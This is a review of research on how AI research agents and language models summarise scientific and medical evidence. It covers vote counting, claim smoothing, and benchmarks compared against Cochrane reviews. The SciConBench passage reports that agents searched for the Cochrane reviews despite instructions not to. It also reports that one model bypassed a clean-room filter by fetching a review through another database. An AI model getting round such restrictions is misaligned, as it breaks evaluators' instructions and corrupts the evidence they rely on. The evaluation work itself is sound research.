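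Counting votes can even suggest the wrong conclusion. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* describes five studies, each with a p-value of 0.10. None is significant at the usual 0.05 threshold, so a vote count would be five to nil against an effect. But combining their p-values gives 0.01, which is fairly strong evidence for an effect. *Why vote-counting is bad* describes three studies whose estimates all lie between −0.3 and −0.4 standard deviations. Counting significant results would make these closely matching estimates look inconsistent.

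McKenzie and Brennan accept counting studies by the direction of their effects, regardless of statistical significance, when reviewers lack the data for a better method. The small solvent study would then count towards a raised risk, because its estimate of 1.1 is above 1. This method still doesn't account for the size of the effects or the studies.

Human reviewers make the same mistake. *Synthesis methods other than meta-analysis were commonly used* examined 100 systematic reviews, 60 of which used a method other than meta-analysis. Of those 60, 54 counted votes, 36 by statistical significance and only 3 by direction. A faithful summary of such a review would repeat its vote count. McKenzie and Brennan add that writers often count votes without realising it, through phrases such as "most studies found". "Two of six studies found no increase" has the same weakness unless the summary also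 gives the estimates or explains why the studies differ.

Some AI search tools show vote counts. Consensus, a search engine for academic papers, has a meter that sorts papers into "yes", "no", "mixed" and "possibly", as aarontay's *A 2025 Deep Dive of Consensus* explains. In an example from Singapore Management University Libraries, the question is whether chess training improves children's academic performance, and the meter shows seven studies for "yes", two for "possibly", four for "mixed" and four for "no". The meter also shows the average journal rank and number of citations for each group, but these are only rough signs of quality.

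How a summary presents results affects whether readers see a conflict. *P-Value, Confidence Intervals, and Statistical Inference* reports that when people saw the results of two studies as confidence intervals, about a third agreed that the studies were broadly consistent, compared with 17% to 20% when they saw significance tests. A summary that gives intervals may therefore keep some readers from seeing a conflict where there is none.

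### What a conflict measure for risk reviews would need

Before comparing results, the measure would have to establish which studies address the same question. In *When Scientific Contradictions Are Lost in Translation*, Zeevi, Jensen and Strome (2026) tested whether models could work out which results to compare. They invented 12 laboratories that had repeated some of each other's experiments. A copying error had swapped all increases and decreases in some laboratories' records, and the models had to identify those records. One answer fitted 23 of 24 clues, while another fitted 22 but agreed better with expected biology.

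When the clues were plain logical statements, GPT-5.6 Sol found the best answer in 90% of 48 cases and Claude Opus 5 in 96%. When the same clues appeared as laboratory reports, GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate fell to 65% and Claude Opus 5's to 27%. Claude Opus 5 chose the rival answer that fit biological expectations in 71% of cases. Its success rate rose to 79% when the researchers rewrote the reports so that biology favoured neither answer.

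Adding one sentence to say that two laboratories had performed each experiment also helped Claude Opus 5. When the researchers asked it to turn the reports into a formal problem, it found the best answer in 44% of cases without the sentence and 92% with it. GPT-5.6 Sol's results changed little in either comparison. The puzzle is artificial, and Zeevi and colleagues do not assume that fitting more clues is always better science. Still, the results suggest that a review team should tell the model which studies are comparable and be wary of its judgement when a study's result is surprising.

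The measure would also need each study's estimate and interval, because studies can agree on the direction of an effect but differ greatly on its size. *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (2025) reproduces a Cochrane analysis of two trials of a cholera vaccine. Compared with a placebo, the vaccine cut the risk by 76% in one trial and 45% in the other. The reviewers' measure of inconsistency, I², was 95%, meaning chance explains very little of the difference. ConflictScore would label both trials as supporting "the vaccine works" and report no conflict, but a health ministry deciding whether to buy the vaccine would want to know about the difference.

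Each group of participants should count only once. If two of the four positive solvent papers followed the same workers, only three independent studies would support the claim, and the share contradicting it would rise from 2/6 to 2/5. Reviewers already correct for this. The meta-analysis *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (2025) counted two articles about the same study as one study, and one article with separate Chinese and American samples as two. A tool that counts documents would count two studies in the first case and one in the second.

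Source quality is harder to include. When Liu and colleagues had a model judge how trustworthy each document was before it answered the TruthfulQA questions again, one model's accuracy rose only from 85.03% to 85.19%. Scientific studies allow more specific judgements. *Kurate* (Vowels and Cummins, 2026) used language models to score 4,347 papers on eight aspects, including statistical power, selective reporting and conflicts of interest. A check could use such scores to give weak studies less weight, but 3,913 of the papers reported randomised trials, while evidence on hazards such as the solvent often comes from cohort studies, which have other weaknesses. Where a review has already rated its studies, those ratings are better for checking faithfulness, because the summary should reflect the reviewers' judgement.

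For the same reason, the measure should compare the summary with what the reviewers wrote about the disagreement, including any explanation they gave for it.

### One-sided answers to debate questions

A simpler check uses only the answer. Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTRACE*, put 168 debate questions to AI search engines and research agents, which search for documents and write a report with citations. A language model labelled each statement in the answers as for, against or neutral towards the view implied in the question. The researchers counted an answer as one-sided unless it contained statements both for and against that view. They counted a one-sided answer as overconfident if its tone was strongly confident. The table shows their results from August 2025.

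| System | One-sided answers | Overconfident answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, deep research | 54.7% | 15.2% |
| YouChat, deep research | 63.1% | 19.6% |
| Perplexity, deep research | 63.1% | 5.6% |
| GPT-5, web search | 69.7% | 16.4% |
| Gemini, deep research | 80.1% | 11.2% |
| Copilot, Think Deeper | 94.8% | 0.0% |

Copilot gave the most one-sided answers but was never overconfident by this definition. An answer can therefore sound cautious without covering both sides, and a check of certainty alone would not detect this.

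Many of the one-sided answers may result from how the researchers phrased the questions. One question was "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?", which invites reasons for one side. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues also show that GPT-5's deep research mode gave one-sided answers to opposite versions of the same debate question, agreeing each time with the view in the question. A review team can reduce this risk by asking "Does the solvent cause kidney cancer?" instead of "Why does the solvent cause kidney cancer?"

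The definition is also crude because it does not compare the balance of the answer with the balance of the evidence. A single opposing sentence is enough for a long report to count as balanced, and a one-sided answer can be correct if nearly all the evidence points one way. The check would pass a solvent report that mentioned the null studies once and then concluded that the solvent causes cancer. SmoothScore addresses that kind of error by measuring whether a report's conclusions are firmer than its sources support.

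## Do research agents draw firmer conclusions than their sources support?

A research agent's report on the solvent could cite every source accurately and still conclude too firmly that the solvent causes kidney cancer. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, call this error "smoothing". They built SmoothScore to measure smoothing and applied it to 5,674 main conclusions from seven systems. About 54% of them lacked an important qualification or had a more serious fault.

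### What counts as smoothing

Singha Roy and colleagues count a claim as smoothed if it meets three conditions:

1. It is a conclusion drawn from combined evidence.
2. Some of the evidence supports at least part of it.
3. As a whole, it is stronger or broader than the body of evidence warrants.

Suppose an agent cites all six solvent studies and concludes, "The solvent raises the risk of kidney cancer in workers." This meets all three conditions for smoothing. Four of the studies support the conclusion, but the evidence is uncertain and the raised risks appear only in highly exposed workers. A wrong figure copied from one study would be an error but not smoothing, because it isn't a conclusion. A claim that the solvent causes deafness, which none of the studies examined, would be a hallucination.

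Smoothing can therefore raise certainty, widen scope, hide disagreement or do all three at once. It is harder to check in a synthesis of several papers than in a summary of one. Belem and colleagues could compare a rewritten finding with the original sentence, but a conclusion drawn from six papers may have no matching sentence in any of them.

### How SmoothScore works

SmoothScore uses language models for all five of its steps. GPT-5-mini carries out the first four and GPT-5 does the scoring.

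1. **Extract the conclusions.** The model picks out the report's main conclusions, usually four to eight, and keeps their hedges and conditions. It would extract the sentence about workers but not the individual study results behind it.
2. **Gather evidence.** Two separate agents go through the full text of each cited document. The support agent looks for findings that back the claim, such as the four raised risks. The skeptic agent looks for findings that contradict or limit it, such as the two null results or a study's failure to record smoking.
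3. **Derive aspects.** An aspect is a topic that bears on the claim. The model proposes aspects for each document and merges the duplicates. For the solvent, they might be exposure level, length of follow-up and control for smoking.
4. **Sort the evidence by aspect.** Findings on the same topic go together, whichever agent found them. A null result from a ten-year study would then appear beside the follow-up times of the positive studies.
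5. **Score the claim.** The judge decides what is the smallest change that would make the claim faithful to the evidence, and this determines the score.

The table gives an invented solvent conclusion for each score. The scores are what the rubric would probably produce.

| Score | Smallest change needed | Conclusion about the solvent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | "It may raise kidney cancer risk in highly exposed workers, but two of six studies found no increase." |
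| 2 | Add a caveat | "It probably raises kidney cancer risk in highly exposed workers, though the evidence is limited." |
| 3 | Change the scope or certainty | "It raises kidney cancer risk in workers." |
| 4 | Narrow or rebalance the whole conclusion | "It is a proven cause of kidney cancer at any level of exposure." |
| 5 | Replace the conclusion | "It is safe even for highly exposed workers." |

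The score for the sentence about workers depends on how the two null studies were designed. If they ended too early to detect many cancers, the main direction of the claim still holds and a 3 seems right. If they followed equally exposed workers for as long as the other studies did, the evidence is two-sided and the judge could justify a 4.

Unlike ConflictScore, SmoothScore does not count how much evidence is on each side. In one example from Singha Roy and colleagues, a report predicted that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers, would become a mainstream way to improve reasoning. The agents found 61 items that supported the claim and 77 that opposed or limited it. The claim still scored only 2, because most of the objections concerned where the technique works, and the report had not said the technique would work everywhere or replace other methods.

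This attention to wording has a drawback for risk reviews. The judge has instructions not to count isolated failures against a claim that something can happen. "The solvent may raise kidney cancer risk in highly exposed workers" could therefore score 1 or 2 even though it omits the two null studies. Singha Roy and colleagues treat scores of 3 or more as material smoothing, so their headline figures may exclude some cautiously worded conclusions that omit a disagreement.

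SmoothScore also examines only the documents that a report cites, so if the agent never cited the two null studies, the skeptic agent could not find them. The order of search results can also affect which evidence an agent reads. In *Search Shapes Conclusions*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave two fairly small open models 200 questions from systematic reviews, with 3,169 candidate studies, and scored the direction of each study's evidence from −1 to 1. Listing supporting studies first instead of opposing ones changed the average score of the studies the models read by 0.24.

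Xiao and colleagues developed a correction that reduced this difference to 0.15. It requires a list of all the candidate studies and a record of how likely the agent was to select each one, and users of a commercial agent may have neither.

### Results for seven systems

Singha Roy and colleagues gave seven systems 125 questions from four benchmarks and scored 868 reports. Four were general models with web search: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5.5. The others were Google's Gemini Deep Research and two open research agents, DR Tulu and QUEST. The table shows the share of conclusions that scored 3 or more on each benchmark, and how the share that scored 4 or more ranged across benchmarks.

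| System | ResearcherBench | ScholarQA-CS2 | DeepResearch Bench II | ResearchRubrics | Scored 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 29% | 32% | 23% | 23% | 2–4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 1–3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 51% | 45% | 52% | 54% | 3–8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 60% | 46% | 54% | 58% | 5–9% |
| DR Tulu | 61% | 68% | 59% | 62% | 7–13% |
| QUEST | 55% | 64% | 68% | 73% | 12–23% |
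| Gemini Deep Research | 93% | 90% | 85% | 92% | 22–35% |

Luna had the best result, on DeepResearch Bench II, but more than a fifth of its main conclusions there were still materially smoothed. The 25% minimum in the paper's introduction applies to each system's average across the benchmarks. On every benchmark, less than 2% of each commercial system's conclusions scored 5, though QUEST reached 7% on DeepResearch Bench II.

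The gap between Gemini and the GPT models is much larger than the uncertainty in their average scores. The differences between Luna and Sol are too small to support a ranking, especially on the two benchmarks with only 17 or 18 questions. OpenAI made both the judge and the two best systems, but the judge's scores agreed with one human annotator's about as closely as a second annotator's did.

The percentages describe main conclusions, so they do not mean that half of all sentences in the reports were wrong. Singha Roy and colleagues did not score any reports written by human experts, so their results cannot show whether people who read the same documents would smooth over less of the uncertainty and disagreement.

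### Newer models

Several of these systems already have successors. Willison (2026), in *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*, lists Sol 6, 6.1 and 6.2 as later versions of Sol. Anthropic has released Claude Sonnet 5.5 and, in November, the more powerful Claude Fable 5.2. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable 5.2.

Gemini's poor result comes from one version of Google's agent. Google's developer guide, *Gemini Deep Research agent*, describes the tested version as designed for speed and efficiency and lists a separate version, Deep Research Max. Both run on Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to *Deep Research Max* (Haas and Tadepalli, 2026). Google has since made a newer model, Gemini 4 Carbon, generally available (Kavukcuoglu, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*, 2026). Singha Roy and colleagues tested neither Deep Research Max nor an agent built on Gemini 4.

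Another experiment suggests that newer models still overstate what their sources establish. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind (2026) asked six systems, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, whether anyone had already studied each of 40 research questions. The questions came from newly accepted papers that appeared after the models were trained, and Zyskind excluded those papers from the search.

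In 43 cases, an answer described a cited paper as covering the question completely or in all but one core part. GPT-6 Astra, acting as an independent grader, found that 34 of these descriptions were wrong. When the systems checked the cited papers separately, they rejected 31 of those 34 descriptions, so they could usually recognise the overstatements they had made in ordinary answers.

The answers in this experiment often sounded cautious overall. GPT-6 Astra correctly judged 98% of the questions to be unstudied when it had to answer yes or no, but it stated this plainly in only 8% of its ordinary answers. It usually described much of the research as already done in related work. The equivalent error in a risk review would be to present a gap in the evidence as nearly filled, for example by citing studies of factory workers as if they had largely answered a question about office workers.

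### Three recurring patterns

Singha Roy and colleagues describe three patterns in the smoothed claims. They do not report how common each pattern is, and a single claim can show more than one.

**Unsupported composition** combines separate findings into a conclusion that none of the sources tested. One report recommended using three techniques together to reduce the computation in a large model. Its claim that this "ensures" the model can grow without a sharp increase in response time scored 3. The cited evidence showed that each technique can reduce computation in particular settings, but nobody had tested the combination, and each technique can add delays of its own.

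A solvent report would make the same error if it concluded that gloves prevent kidney cancer because one study showed that workers absorb the solvent through their skin and another linked inhaling it to the cancer. A citation check could still find support for both cited facts. *HiEviDR-Bench* (2026), which tested 16 models on research tasks, also found that the models' main weakness was in combining evidence and reasoning about claims, more than in writing fluent reports.

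**Scope expansion** means dropping the conditions under which a result holds. One report claimed that models built on self-attention, which relates all parts of an input to each other, need "substantially fewer parameters" and are less prone to overfitting (learning quirks of the training data). But the evidence showed that some image models of this type needed less computing in particular comparisons. Such models often have at least as many parameters as competing models, and they can overfit more when data are scarce. This claim scored 4.

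**Premature closure** means presenting an open problem as solved. One report did this with federated distillation, which lets institutions such as hospitals train models together without pooling their raw data. It claimed that the method "fundamentally resolves" the problem of differences between the institutions' data while "strictly preserving" privacy. The sources showed that the method only reduces both problems. Performance still falls as the data become more different, and privacy attacks remain possible. The judge gave this claim a 5.

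The wording of a question may encourage these errors. Singha Roy and colleagues noticed more smoothing when a question asked which of two approaches was more promising and why. When asked this about two ways of building models that handle both text and images, Luna chose the approach that turns images into tokens, as language models do with text, over one based on diffusion, which builds an image by gradually removing noise.

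Luna's conclusion scored 4 because the evidence was mixed. In one paper, people preferred images from Emu3, a token-based model, to those from a diffusion model, but Emu3 scored lower on an automatic test. Several other studies favoured diffusion or a mixture of both approaches.

Broad requests for an overview also seemed to produce more smoothing, since an agent could extend one result to a whole topic or merge several into a single statement. These patterns were observed in examples, and the researchers did not ask the same question in both neutral and comparative forms, so comparative questions may just have more disputed evidence. The possible effect of comparative wording matters for risk work because an official may ask which of two chemicals is safer when no study has compared them directly.

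### How much of their sources the agents open

An agent can cite a page after seeing only a short extract in its search results. On ResearcherBench, Luna opened 95 of the 496 documents it cited (19%), and in 45 of its 65 reports it opened none. The median extract it received was 585 characters long, about a short paragraph. An extract that short can state a study's main result but leave out the doses, the limitations and the results for other groups.

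Sonnet 5 opened 34 of 1,458 cited documents, or 2%. This figure is harder to interpret because Anthropic's search tool returns page content in an encrypted form, so the researchers could not tell how much text Sonnet 5 received from the search itself. The same applies to Opus 5.5.

The table compares the systems' reading and smoothing on ResearcherBench.

| System | Documents cited per report | Cited links opened | Conclusions scoring 3 or more |
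|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.9 | 28% | 27% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8.6 | 19% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 18.8 | 1% | 51% |
| QUEST | 9.8 | 74% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 21.6 | 2% | 60% |
| DR Tulu | 17.4 | 0.5% | 61% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 39.2 | Not available | 93% |

QUEST opened by far the most links and still smoothed more than half of its conclusions. However, another model read each page and gave QUEST only selected passages and a short summary, based on QUEST's stated search goal. If that goal was to find evidence of harm, the passages might omit a null result for another group.

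The comparison between systems cannot show whether reading more would help, because the systems also differ in their models, training and search tools. An experiment with Luna and Sonnet 5 provides better evidence. Giving them full documents helped somewhat, and it helped much more when combined with instructions to match conclusions to the evidence.

A research agent that finds the relevant evidence may still reach the wrong conclusion if it stops at the first plausible answer. *DRNOISE* (2026) tested agents on collections where misleading summaries gave a direct answer but the underlying records supported a different one. The agents sometimes found the correct evidence but accepted the summaries' answer instead of working one out from the records. For the solvent, an agent could similarly accept a press release's claim of a proven cancer risk, even if it had also found the six studies.

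### Do longer reports and more sources cause smoothing?

The amount of material Gemini had to combine might explain its smoothing, since it wrote the longest reports and usually cited the most documents. Singha Roy and colleagues compared 28 averages, one for each of the seven systems on each of the four benchmarks. Smoothing tended to be higher where reports cited more documents, with a linear correlation of 0.59. The rank correlation was weaker, at 0.37, and narrowly missed statistical significance.

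Much of the linear correlation comes from Gemini's four points, and without them the correlation in the published averages falls to about 0.2. The 28 points also come from only seven systems, so they are not independent. Gemini could smooth more because of its model or instructions, and happen to cite more.

The measurement method could also contribute. The skeptic agent searches every cited document, so a report with 40 documents gives it more chances to find an objection than a report with 10. The judge is told to ignore the number of items, but a larger collection is still more likely to contain one strong counterexample.

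Comparing reports by the same system on the same benchmark removes many of these differences. In that comparison, the correlation between the number of cited documents and smoothing falls to almost zero (0.03 on average), though it was 0.27 for Sol and −0.19 for DR Tulu. Report length had a small correlation with smoothing (0.12), which was positive for all seven systems. But this accounts for only about 1% of the variation in the rankings (0.12²), and longer reports may be answering harder questions.

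These results give little reason to expect that shorter reports or fewer sources would prevent smoothing. But they do not rule out an effect, because the researchers did not have the same agent answer the same question at different lengths or with different numbers of sources.

### Applying the results to risk questions

Most of the test questions have little to do with risk. ResearcherBench supplied 65 questions about AI research and ScholarQA-CS2 supplied 25 about computer science, together 72% of the total. Singha Roy and colleagues selected the other 35 from 167 candidates in two broader benchmarks, keeping only questions that required combining a body of literature and had no single correct answer. Smoothing would probably be less common on questions with a settled answer, but risk reviews often address open questions.

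The sources also differ. AI papers often compare methods on standard tests and rarely grade the certainty of a whole body of evidence. An agent that finds a Cochrane or IPCC review could copy its certainty rating, which might reduce smoothing. An agent that works from individual studies would have to judge bias, dose and length of follow-up, and a mistake about any of these could make its conclusion too firm. SmoothScore's overall rate and its ranking of the systems may therefore not hold for risk reviews.

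## Do language models match expert reviews when evidence is weak or mixed?

Health questions allow a more direct test than SmoothScore because experts have already answered thousands of them in systematic reviews. Researchers can give a model a review's question and compare its answer with the reviewers' conclusion. The two often differ, especially when the reviewers found the evidence too weak to settle the question.

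Models can be compared with expert reviews in two ways. In a closed test, the model picks an answer from a fixed list, such as "higher", "lower" or "no difference", and a program marks it right or wrong. This makes marking easy, but it cannot show whether the model would word its own answer too strongly. In an open test, the model writes a conclusion in its own words, and a judge compares it with the reviewers' conclusion claim by claim. This is closer to how people use research agents, but the score depends on how the judge splits and compares the claims.

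### Choosing between fixed answers

*Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* introduces MedEvidence, a test with 284 questions from 100 Cochrane reviews. The paper's first version, from May 2025, tested 24 models, and the final version, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026, tested 25. Each question asks whether an outcome is higher, lower or the same with one treatment compared with another. The model doesn't have to search for evidence because it receives the studies behind the reviewers' answer, as full papers where free copies exist and as abstracts otherwise. It explains its reasoning and then chooses one of five answers.

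| Answer | When it is correct |
|---|---|
| Higher | The reviewers reported an increase, with or without a hedge |
| Lower | The reviewers reported a decrease, with or without a hedge |
| No difference | The reviewers reported no difference, or no significant one |
| Uncertain effect | The reviewers analysed the data but could not draw a conclusion |
| Insufficient data | No study gave the reviewers enough data to analyse |

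The test counts both "may reduce" and "reduces" as "lower", so it misses much of what this kind of summary can get wrong. If the solvent review were in MedEvidence, the correct answer for its finding that the solvent "may raise" the risk would be "higher", and a model that treated the solvent as a proven cause of cancer would get full marks.

Even so, the best model, DeepSeek V3, chose the right answer only 62.4% of the time (95% interval 56% to 68%), and GPT-4.1 scored 60.4%. Memory doesn't explain much of this performance, since DeepSeek V3 scored 32% when the researchers withheld the studies.

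Three clinicians answered 20 of the questions, spending about ten minutes on each, and averaged 72%. Twenty questions are too few to establish that clinicians do better than the best models, but the result suggests that the task is hard for people too, at least when they have much less time than a Cochrane team.

Some of the weaker models also lost marks for formatting. The program accepted only an exact match with one of the five answers, and eight models gave a valid answer less than 60% of the time. DeepSeek V3 once lost a mark for putting the right answer in bold. The best models' scores are therefore a better guide to how well models judge evidence than the average across all models.

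All the models did poorly on questions where the right answer was "uncertain effect". The better ones rarely chose it and often confused it with "no difference". The distinction matters to a decision-maker because "no difference" is a result, while "uncertain effect" means there is no usable result.

One question was about a school trial comparing daily coronavirus tests with ten days of isolation for contacts of a case. The rate of symptomatic infection with daily tests was 0.96 times the rate with isolation, with an interval from 0.75 to 1.22. Cochrane's reviewers considered the effect on infections uncertain because the interval was wide and many staff had no test results. None of the models chose "uncertain effect". DeepSeek V3 answered "no difference" and mentioned neither problem, although it had the full paper. Reading the solvent's interval, 0.95 to 1.5, as "no difference" would reassure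 workers about a substance that might raise their risk by half.

### When few studies agree with the review

Accuracy also depended on how many of the individual studies supported the reviewers' answer. DeepSeek V3 was right 92% of the time when all of them did and 41% of the time when none did. The researchers conclude that models struggle to weigh the quality of conflicting studies.

However, the researchers used DeepSeek V3 itself to determine which studies agreed with the review. They gave it one study at a time, asked the same question, and counted the study as agreeing if the model's answer matched the reviewers'.

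This could exaggerate the trend. Suppose the model misreads a study that supports the reviewers' answer. The study then counts as disagreeing, and the model will probably misread it again when it answers with all the studies. Its accuracy would fall as measured agreement fell, even if real conflict between studies made no difference. The problem is worst for questions with only one study, where the label mostly reflects whether the model can answer the question correctly.

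Two clinicians each relabelled 50 questions and agreed with DeepSeek V3's labels 74% of the time, so roughly one label in four is open to dispute. The trend is more credible because other models, which did not assign the labels, also showed it, but they and DeepSeek V3 may misread the same studies.

Agreement with the review can also be low when the studies don't conflict with each other. For example, three trials compared continuous chest compressions with compressions paused for rescue breaths when untrained bystanders gave CPR. None of the trials found a significant difference, but their pooled results showed better survival with continuous compressions (relative risk 1.21, interval 1.01 to 1.46). A model answered "no difference" on the grounds that all three trials had found similar survival rates. The trials agreed with one another, but the model wrongly counted non-significant results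 instead of combining the estimates.

The reviewers' own certainty ratings allow a cleaner comparison because no model assigned them. Model accuracy rose steadily from very low to high certainty. Part of this trend arises because models avoid answering "uncertain". Reviewers mostly give that answer when the evidence is poor, so most of the questions where it is correct have low certainty ratings.

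The researchers also wrote an expert-guided prompt to make the models more sceptical. They told the model to act as the author of a Cochrane review, summarise each study's design and participants, and grade each study's evidence on a scale from systematic reviews of trials down to expert opinion. The model then answered the question from its own summaries.

Models still did worse on low-certainty evidence with this prompt, which told them to grade the evidence. It helped the five models that had done worst with the basic prompt, but several of the best ones got worse, and DeepSeek V3's accuracy fell by nearly 20%. One possible reason is that the summaries left out numbers or flaws that the model needed for its final answer.

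### Finding flaws in a trial

To be sceptical of a weak study, a model first has to recognise that it is weak. Lai, Lin and Liu (2026), in *Evaluating the Accuracy of Large Language Models in Risk-of-Bias Assessment*, tested this on 29 randomised trials from 11 Cochrane reviews. OpenAI's o3-mini-high rated each trial twice on the five sources of bias in Cochrane's official tool:

- how investigators assigned participants to groups
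- departures from the planned treatment
- missing data
- how investigators measured the outcome
- selective reporting of results

The model's ratings matched those of Cochrane's reviewers 73% of the time in the first round and 76% in the second. A program that always answered "low risk" would have done better, matching them 79% of the time, because the reviewers had rated the risk as low in 114 of the 145 cases.

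The reviewers raised concerns in the other 31 cases. In the first round, the model missed 12 of these and raised 27 concerns that the reviewers had not. In the second, it missed 14 and raised 21 that the reviewers had not. Risk of bias is one reason to lower a GRADE rating, so a model that misses a flaw may rate the evidence as more certain than it should.

In about three quarters of the disagreements, the model had found the same information in the paper as the reviewers but judged it differently, so extracting information more accurately would not fix these cases. Some of them may also be reasonable disagreements. The model dates from early 2025, and newer ones may do better.

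### Writing a conclusion from the open web

*Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (Jung, Diniz and colleagues, 2026) introduces SciConBench, an open test that had grown to 9,214 questions by October 2026. Each question comes from the stated objectives of a Cochrane review. The system being tested searches the web and writes a one-paragraph answer, which is compared with the reviewers' published conclusion.

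Language models split both texts into atomic facts and compare them. The judge labels each fact that the system wrote as supported by the review, contradicted by it or neither. It also labels each fact in the reviewers' conclusion as covered by the system's text or not. Jung and colleagues found that this judge agreed with doctors about as well as the doctors agreed with one another. They calculate three scores:

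- **Factual precision** = (supported facts ÷ all facts the system wrote) × (1 − contradicted facts ÷ all facts the system wrote)
- **Factual recall** = reference facts covered ÷ all reference facts
- **F1** = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose a system writes ten facts about the solvent. The review supports six, contradicts one, and does not include the other three. Precision is 0.6 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.54. If the text covers three of the six facts in the reviewers' conclusion, recall is 3 ÷ 6 = 0.50. F1 is 2 × 0.54 × 0.50 ÷ 1.04 = 0.52. F1 is low if either score is low, so a system cannot do well by writing one safe sentence or by listing everything it finds.

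A system with web access can also look up the Cochrane review and copy its conclusion, a problem known as benchmark leakage. Jung and colleagues therefore ran the test both with open web access and in a "clean room", where a filter removed Cochrane's own pages, pages that mentioned Cochrane or the review's title, and search results newer than the review.

The study used 268 reviews that appeared after the models' training data ended. The table shows average F1 scores for six of the eight systems. Three of them could also answer without any tools.

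| System | No web access | Web, reviews blocked | Web, reviews available |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-deep-research | – | 0.337 | 0.508 |
| o4-mini-deep-research | – | 0.315 | 0.427 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.332 | 0.300 | 0.344 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.291 | 0.297 | 0.382 |
| Sonar Reasoning Pro | – | 0.220 | 0.392 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.239 | 0.194 | 0.213 |

Blocking access to the reviews lowered every system's score by between 0.020 and 0.172, leaving the best score at 0.337. Without the reviews, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro did no better, or barely better, when they searched the web than when they answered from memory.

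The systems' search records support the explanation that they were finding the answers. In *AI Is Already Giving Medical Conclusions. Are They Any Good?*, Jung describes agents that looked for the Cochrane reviews despite instructions not to. In the clean room, the filter acted on 82% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's Google searches. DeepSeek-V4-Pro once bypassed the filter by recalling a review's identification number and requesting the article from another database. Jung and colleagues then blocked that route.

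The filter may also have blocked some legitimate evidence, since other research papers mention Cochrane too. This probably explains only a small part of the drop, because a manual check of 150 search results and pages found few that were wrongly blocked.

If a good review of a hazard exists, a user would want the agent to find it, so the scores with reviews available are more relevant. The clean-room scores are more relevant for a new chemical that nobody has reviewed.

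Newer models have improved only slightly on these results. In September 2026, Jung and colleagues tested seven recent models in the clean room on 185 reviews. GPT-6.1 Sol reached an F1 of 0.411, and the other six scored between 0.299 and 0.324. Claude Opus 5.5 covered the most reference facts (recall 0.481) but had the lowest precision (0.264). The reviews differ from those in the first test, so the gain over 0.337 is approximate. Some of the reviews go back to July 2025, so the newest models may have seen a few in training.

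### How the conclusions go wrong

Most failures occurred after the search. Jung and colleagues read 20 randomly chosen records of how a system reached its conclusion. In 18, the system made mistakes combining the evidence, and in 6 it searched badly or chose unsuitable studies. Some systems turned "very uncertain" evidence into a claim that a treatment works, even when they had found the Cochrane review. Others reported precise effect sizes that were in none of their sources.

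One of the errors was about the DASH diet, which aims to lower blood pressure. Gemini 3 Pro wrote that "high-quality evidence" showed the diet reduced cardiovascular disease. Cochrane's reviewers had rated the certainty of the evidence as low to very low and called the effect on heart attacks, strokes and deaths inconclusive.

Another system, Sonar Reasoning Pro, merged separate outcomes. Cochrane's reviewers had concluded that programmes for young children with obesity may slightly improve quality of life, but the system reported that such programmes "consistently improve" exercise, diet and knowledge about obesity. Both errors resemble what MedEvidence found in the closed test, where models tended to choose a definite answer over an uncertain one.

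### Contradictions in consumer tools

Jung and colleagues also put the 268 questions to three tools that patients and doctors already use. OpenEvidence is a service for clinicians, and Google's AI Overview and AI Mode answer questions from anyone who searches. All three could find the Cochrane reviews.

| Tool | F1 | Facts that contradict the review | Answers with at least one contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
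| OpenEvidence | 0.522 | 3.0% | 50.8% |
| Google AI Overview | 0.384 | 5.5% | 56.3% |
| Google AI Mode | 0.361 | 6.2% | 59.0% |

About half or more of each tool's answers contradicted the review at least once. The last column makes the tools look more alike than they are, because longer answers have more chances to contradict the review. OpenEvidence's answers contained about 28 facts on average, compared with about 17 for Google's tools. Each of its facts was about half as likely as one of theirs to contradict the review.

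The last column is also sensitive to mistakes by the judge because each answer contains so many facts. If the judge wrongly flagged 2% of facts, 43% of answers with 28 facts would appear to contain a contradiction (1 − 0.98²⁸).

Some apparent contradictions may also be differences in scope. Jung and colleagues give an example, about surgery for bleeding in the brain, in which o3-deep-research reported an effect in the wrong direction. The system wrote that early open surgery had not significantly improved survival or recovery, while Cochrane's reviewers had concluded that surgery to remove the clot may improve both. Both statements could be true, because the system described one type of operation and the reviewers described a broader group. The system's answer would still mislead a doctor who wanted to know about surgery in general.

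### A test on 102 articles about the weather

MedEvidence and SciConBench both rely on Cochrane reviews, most of which pool medical trials. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a review of research on the "Spanish plume", a weather pattern linked to severe thunderstorms in western Europe. Human reviewers had found 102 articles that used the term, but only 18 discussed the plume in any depth, and the rest mentioned it in passing. They also found that scientists used the term for different things, which had caused lasting confusion.

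The researchers first tested whether AI tools could find the articles. The best of five tools found 42, and all five together found 57. Logging in to a university library raised one coding agent's total from 42 to 82 and another's from 15 to 79. Without the login, the tools together found 78% of the articles from 2020 onwards but only 48% of those from 1995 to 2019. If the older studies of a hazard disagree with the newer ones, an agent without library access could miss much of the disagreement.

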